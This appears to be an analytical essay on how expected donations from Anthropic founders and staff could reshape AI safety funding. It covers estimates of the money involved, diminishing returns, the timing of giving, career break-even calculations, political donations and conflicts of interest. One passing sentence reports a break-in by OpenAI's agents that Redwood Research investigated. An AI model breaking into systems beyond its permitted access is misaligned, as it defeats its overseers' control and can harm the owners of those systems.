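The same estimator expects donors to give about $1.6 billion to AI safety nonprofits in 2026, including $1.2 billion from Coefficient Giving. The $1.2 billion may be a little high, because *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) puts Coefficient's annual spending on all causes at about $1 billion, though that figure may be out of date.

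Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, assumes that the new donors will want to spend 10% of their money a year. At that rate, $72 billion would provide about $7 billion a year, more than four times the current total. The pessimistic estimate of $19 billion would provide $1.9 billion a year, enough to more than double the current total. Not all of this money would be new, because the investors' part includes money that already supports today's grants.

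How much money does the field need? The estimator's answer is that $7 billion, set aside now, would fund AI safety nonprofits until superintelligence. Spending starts at $1.5 billion a year and grows 1.6-fold each year, while invested money doubles each year. To cover spending *t* years from now, a donor needs 1.5 × (1.6 ÷ 2)^*t* billion dollars today. Adding this up over all future years gives

1.5 ÷ ln(2 ÷ 1.6) ≈ $6.7 billion.

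On this view, AI safety nonprofits will soon have far more money available than they can use. But this conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that money doubles every year. If it grows 1.7-fold instead, the cost of funding the field rises to about $25 billion. At the 5% return that Dickens uses, funding the field would cost about $9 billion for three years, $26 billion for five, and well over $200 billion for ten. So the claim that lab money could cover the whole field is much safer if timelines are short. The claim also assumes that the field's budget can keep growing by 60% a year and no faster, although a large influx of new money might well change that rate.

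### Reasons to expect less

The share price could fall a long way before donors can sell. The listing put only about 8% of the company on the market, while lockups cover about 15.5 billion shares, and MarketWatch expects their release to push the price down. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* describes a recent precedent, the sharp fall in the shares of Cerebras, an AI chip company, in the six months after it listed.

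Investors already know the release dates, so today's price should reflect at least some of the coming supply of shares. A collapse in the AI industry would be more serious. If the shares fell 80% below the listing price, the $72 billion would become about $14 billion, still nine years of giving at the current rate. The pessimistic estimate of $19 billion would become less than $4 billion.

Donors could also break their promises, and the founders' pledges are not legally enforceable. There is some evidence that the founders intend to keep them. The Associated Press reports that Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan were discussing which charitable causes do the most good when they were still doctoral students. Staff who have already moved shares into a donor-advised fund cannot take them back, so this smaller sum is more certain to go to charity than the founders' money.

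Donors seem more likely to delay giving than to break their promises. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Anthropic's staff are busy, and choosing good grants takes time, so some may put off the decision until it no longer matters. But Soskis expects AI donors to move faster than earlier ones because they feel great danger and great promise. Daffy's chief executive also expects them to give quickly, though his company sells the accounts they would use.

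Ransohoff reports that foundations pay out 5 to 9% of their assets a year on average, and donor-advised funds 20 to 25%. If Anthropic's staff behave like the average holder, their money won't sit idle for decades. But many accounts could pay out almost nothing even with averages this high, and the OpenAI Foundation's payout rate has so far been far below both ranges.

Much of the money will go to other causes. Faisal lists GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, among the likely recipients, and animal welfare groups are also preparing for new donations. The US Treasury secretary has said that at least one Anthropic co-founder will donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. The estimates above already allow for this by assuming that only about a fifth of the founders' and staff's giving will go to good AI safety work. Some critics think even a fifth is too high,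 because people who grew rich at an AI company may prefer to fund uncontroversial research that AI companies would have done anyway.

Effective altruists previously expected a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but that wealth disappeared when the company collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest backers. FTX's charitable Future Fund left many promised grants unpaid, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

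Anthropic differs from FTX because its shares trade publicly, whereas FTX's apparent wealth depended on misusing customers' deposits. But even without fraud, a charity that hires staff based on a pledge can run out of money if the shares fall or the donor hesitates. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. AI safety organisations will find that difficult because Coefficient already provides about three quarters of the field's money, and several of the new donors will hold shares in the same company.

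## What the new money does to the value of one donor or one worker

Jeff Kaufman normally gives away half his income, but in December 2025 he was thinking of giving from his savings as well. He explains why in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (Kaufman 2025). Suppose other donors will give his favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000 to add. If he splits it evenly, the charity gets $1.1 million this year and $10.1 million next year, whereas if he gives it all now, it gets $1.2 million and then $10 million. The $100,000 he could give in either year would add 9% to the charity's funding this year or 1% next year.

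Kaufman had also learned from running the Nucleic Acid Observatory that programmes take time to grow. A charity whose income rises tenfold will soon reach its absorption capacity, the amount it can spend well in a year. Early donations can raise that limit by paying for the staff and systems the charity will need to use later donations. Kaufman wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Coefficient Giving began funding it, and he didn't want to repeat that mistake.

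He and his wife Julia ended up donating 81% of their income in 2025. He reasons that savings will only improve their own lives if the world stays fairly normal, which he thinks is increasingly unlikely. (He adds that people shouldn't give so much that they would be destitute if they turned out to be wrong. His family's net worth still rose by 18% over the year after inflation, thanks to the stock market.)

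### How quickly a dollar loses value

The simplest model of diminishing returns makes the marginal value of a dollar, *v*, inversely proportional to total funding, *F*:

*v* = *k* ÷ *F*

Here *k* is a constant. Every doubling of funding adds the same amount of good and halves the good that one more dollar can do. In Kaufman's example, the $100,000 does almost nine times as much good this year as next year. It would have to grow to about $909,000 to make up for a year's delay.

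Two people writing on online forums guessed that doubling a cause's funding would roughly halve the value of the marginal grant, as in this model. One thought marginal AI safety grants were already several times worse than the average grant.

Some evidence suggests that the value falls more slowly. A grantmaker at Coefficient reported that his team had tripled its staff in a year and roughly tripled its grants, with about the same impact per dollar. The team was judging its own work, but if it is right, it had been short of people to find good grants rather than of good grants to fund.

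Some kinds of spending can also grow faster than research. One proposal is to put billions into media campaigns and political organising, because film studios, advertisers and lobbyists already know how to use large budgets. But they could easily spend the money without achieving much. A recent documentary about AI opened in 786 US cinemas and took only about $713,000. The proposal recommends that campaigners make films for streaming services instead.

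### What the listing changed

Large funders could already have removed most of Kaufman's advantage. If they expected much more money to arrive in 2027, they should have spent more in 2025 and 2026, until a dollar did as much good in one year as in another. One commenter thought it would be surprising if they had badly misjudged this. They seem to have increased their spending, since estimates of the field's annual spending have risen from about $1 billion to about $1.6 billion. But Coefficient can't easily spend five times as much, because it needs people to assess the grants. Its technical AI safety team gave out $140 million in 2025 with only three people investigating grants.

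Kaufman worried that Anthropic might take a long time to go public. At the time, the median forecast on a prediction market was June 2027, and the rumoured valuation was $300 billion. Anthropic went public seven months earlier than that forecast, at five times the rumoured valuation.

Most of the staff's money is unavailable until spring at the earliest, and the Associated Press reports that nonprofits aren't counting on an immediate windfall. Anthropic's early commitments have mostly gone to other causes. Canelakes lists $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. Before the listing, someone who had spoken to about half a dozen founders of global health and wellbeing charities said that none had mentioned interest from Anthropic staff, and that all were looking for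 other income or preparing to close if their next grant application failed.

Kaufman's argument therefore still holds for perhaps another year, though giving now has a smaller advantage than in his example. If AI safety funding rises from $1.6 billion to $7 billion a year, a dollar given now does about four times as much good as one given after the rise. If funding only doubles, a dollar given now does twice as much. Few investments could grow enough in a year or two to make up the difference in either case, though a donor could still do more good by saving for an intelligence explosion in which money buys far more work. Giving early has no such advantage for a charity that the new donors ignore, since its funding won't rise.

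### One career with five times the funding

A fall in *v* raises the break-even donation, the amount at which donating and direct work do equal good. Suppose a software engineer who can donate $100,000 a year has an offer from an AI safety nonprofit. Hiring the engineer instead of the next-best candidate would do as much extra good as donating $50,000 a year at today's funding levels, and the engineer could still donate $10,000 a year from the nonprofit salary. The break-even donation is therefore $60,000 a year, so the engineer would do more good by staying in software.

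If funding rises fivefold, to about $8 billion a year, a dollar does a fifth as much good. It then takes $250,000 in donations to match the same work, and the break-even donation rises to $260,000. The job does as much good as before, but a $100,000 donation does only as much as $20,000 used to. The engineer should switch to direct work once funding has grown by 80%.

The weakest assumption here is that the engineer's work keeps its full value. Some of the new money will pay for more researchers, so one more researcher will probably matter less too. Higher salaries may also attract better runners-up for the job. If the engineer's extra contribution loses 80% of its value, as a donated dollar does, the break-even donation returns to $60,000.

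| | Extra work keeps all its value | Keeps 60% | Keeps 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dollar does half as much good | $110,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| A dollar does a fifth as much good | $260,000 | $160,000 | $60,000 |

The engineer should take the job only if the break-even donation is above $100,000. Extra funding therefore strengthens the case for direct work only if the work keeps more of its value than a donation does. This is most likely where money can't easily buy more of the work. The shortage of senior researchers that MATS found is one such case, but a junior post with hundreds of good applicants probably isn't.

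### The case for direct work

Founding an organisation becomes more valuable as money becomes plentiful. Suppose a new group spends $2 million a year, and each dollar does as much good as a marginal dollar does today. If funding has risen fivefold, that $2 million would otherwise have gone to grants that do a fifth as much good per dollar. The group therefore adds the equivalent of $1.6 million a year in today's donations. With a one in ten chance of success, its expected value is $160,000 a year, compared with $20,000 for the engineer's $100,000 donation. The founders share the credit with their staff, who could also have done something else, but the difference is large.

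One forum writer recommends founding or piloting projects now for this reason, and expects people who start direct work early to have the experience that organisations can't find later. The main reply is that founders need money before they can start, and that new advocacy groups usually can't use millions well in their first couple of years.

Two bloggers have argued over whether earning to give should be the default. One thinks it should, because few people are geniuses or saints and everyone else can do the most good with money. In that blogger's example, a tech worker in London who moves from an average salary to a good one can raise their annual donations from about $10,000 to $55,000.

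The other blogger expects cheaper AI labour to replace this worker within two to six years, so the donations would total perhaps $100,000 to $300,000. The worker could instead spend those years preparing for advanced AI or creating jobs for other people who want to help. A reader objected that this assumes a singularity is coming soon. The bloggers disagree less about AI safety itself, because the first one makes an exception for it in a footnote, arguing that it needs very good people, whom money can't simply provide.

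AI may replace researchers as well as tech workers. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents, working without help, completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

A graduate who needs two years of training would start work at the end of 2028. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher before then, and AI may by that point do most junior research cheaply. Someone who can already lead a team or advise a regulator faces less of this risk and can start now.

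Personal fit could outweigh all of this. People who dislike research will probably do it badly, and some people work much harder when they can see the results of their own work. But people may be too quick to decide that they aren't needed. A developer at a charity that promotes giving wrote that stronger developers who never applied would have achieved far more in the same job, and doubted that those developers' extra donations made up for the difference.

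### Where outside donors keep an advantage

If the engineer stays in software, the best donations may be to causes that donors with lab wealth can't or won't fund. Funding for those causes stays flat, so a donated dollar does as much good as before and the break-even donation stays at $60,000.

Political campaigns are one such cause. US law limits what one person can give a candidate, so a billionaire can give a congressional campaign no more than an engineer can. Kaufman lists a $7,000 gift in March 2026 to Manny Rutinel, a candidate for Congress in Colorado. That is the legal maximum from one person to a federal candidate for a primary and general election combined.

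Anthropic's staff can make the same gifts. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026) reports that employees had given $401,250 to campaigns supporting Rutinel and three other politicians.

The limits also don't apply to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that groups favouring AI safety had become a major source of election money by October. Leading the Future, a rival super PAC that started with more than $100 million, had reported no new donations in the previous quarter. Small donors therefore have an advantage in gifts to candidates but not in election spending generally.

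Outside donors are also better placed to fund 501(c)(4) groups, which can lobby freely but can't offer donors a tax deduction. Anthropic matches only gifts to 501(c)(3) charities. An early employee with a 3-to-1 match can turn $1 of shares into $4 for a charity, but a lobbying group would get only the $1. The group's work would have to be four times as good per dollar to match the charity's, even before counting taxes. An outside donor loses only the deduction, so at a 35% tax rate the group's work has to be about 1.5 times as good.

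But lobbying groups do get some lab money. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that it had given a total of $40 million to Public First Action, which works with both parties on AI safeguards. The group can't use this money to influence elections.

Lab money could bias the organisations that check the labs' work, or make them look biased. Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of its models require outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of those rules, has noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company's work.

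METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that it doesn't accept money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It has usually been stricter in practice and has declined donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published policies on gifts from lab staff.

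METR refuses lab money but isn't necessarily short of funds, so donors should still ask what it would do with more. A large grant from elsewhere can also leave an organisation dependent on one funder. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, which investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant. The grant comes from Coefficient, whose founders were early investors in Anthropic. An employee of another nonprofit with few funders wrote that they spend much of their time worrying about fundraising, although it isn't their job.

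### Will lab donors fund critics of the labs?

Transformer expects little Anthropic money to reach PauseAI, Evitable or MIRI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient, Transformer's main funder, of refusing to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing AI companies down. Some critics consider this a convenient view for someone who works at an AI company.

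Others complain that Anthropic's allies fund too many warnings about AI. Crozier (2026) makes this charge in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, about groups that present themselves as independent. *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (爱范儿, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a similar accusation by the blogger Kevin Bass, who thinks the same circle promotes fears about AI and then receives money and authority to deal with them.

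Both complaints could be right. Donors with lab shares might pay for research and regulation but avoid groups that want to stop their company's main work. Funders could also reject a group calling for a pause because they doubt its methods, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason led to the rejection.

Not all lab staff agree with their employers. 爱范儿 reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of risking human lives to build AGI. Former employees who agree with him and own shares might well fund a pause campaign.

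For now, donors without ties to the labs seem to do more good by funding pause groups than charities that lab staff already like, if they think a pause would help. This advantage could shrink quickly, because large donors outside the labs can move money to whatever lab donors neglect, and a few of them could fill a small group's budget.

### Working at an AI lab

A job at an AI lab combines work, equity and giving. Suppose a new employee at Anthropic receives $400,000 of shares a year (another invented figure) and pledges a quarter of them. With the 1-to-1 match for recent hires, charities get $200,000, twice what the software engineer gives. But if colleagues' donations help push the value of a donated dollar down to a fifth of what it is today, that $200,000 does only as much good as $40,000 does now. The shares also vest over several years, so someone who joins in 2027 may receive most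 of them too late to help if AGI arrives around 2028.

An employee may have more influence through colleagues' donations than through their own. Fortune (2026) reports that campaigners against factory farming have held informal dinners with staff at AI companies, including OpenAI, and that many younger founders and employees seem eager to give early. A colleague who understands AI safety charities could hold similar conversations without needing an invitation. Persuading ten people to each give $100,000 one year earlier would probably do more good than donating a single year's matched shares.

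For anyone joining a lab now, the work matters more than the equity. The main objection to joining is also about the work, which may speed up the technology the employee is worried about. This is clearest for engineers who make models more capable, but safety research can also make a model easier to sell. 80,000 Hours defines earning to give as requiring a job that does no harm, so people who share Coxon's view can't count most lab jobs as earning to give.

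The usual defence, replaceability, is that an employee adds little harm if someone else would take the job and do the same work. But then the employee also adds little good through the work, which leaves only the donations. The defence is most useful to a safety researcher who is much better than the runner-up and doesn't speed up the company's other work.

Lab employees also lose some of an outsider's independence. METR might refuse their money, depending on their role, and the publisher of Transformer currently refuses personal donations from all employees of frontier AI companies. Employees may also find it harder to judge whether their company is moving too fast when their savings and planned donations both depend on its share price.
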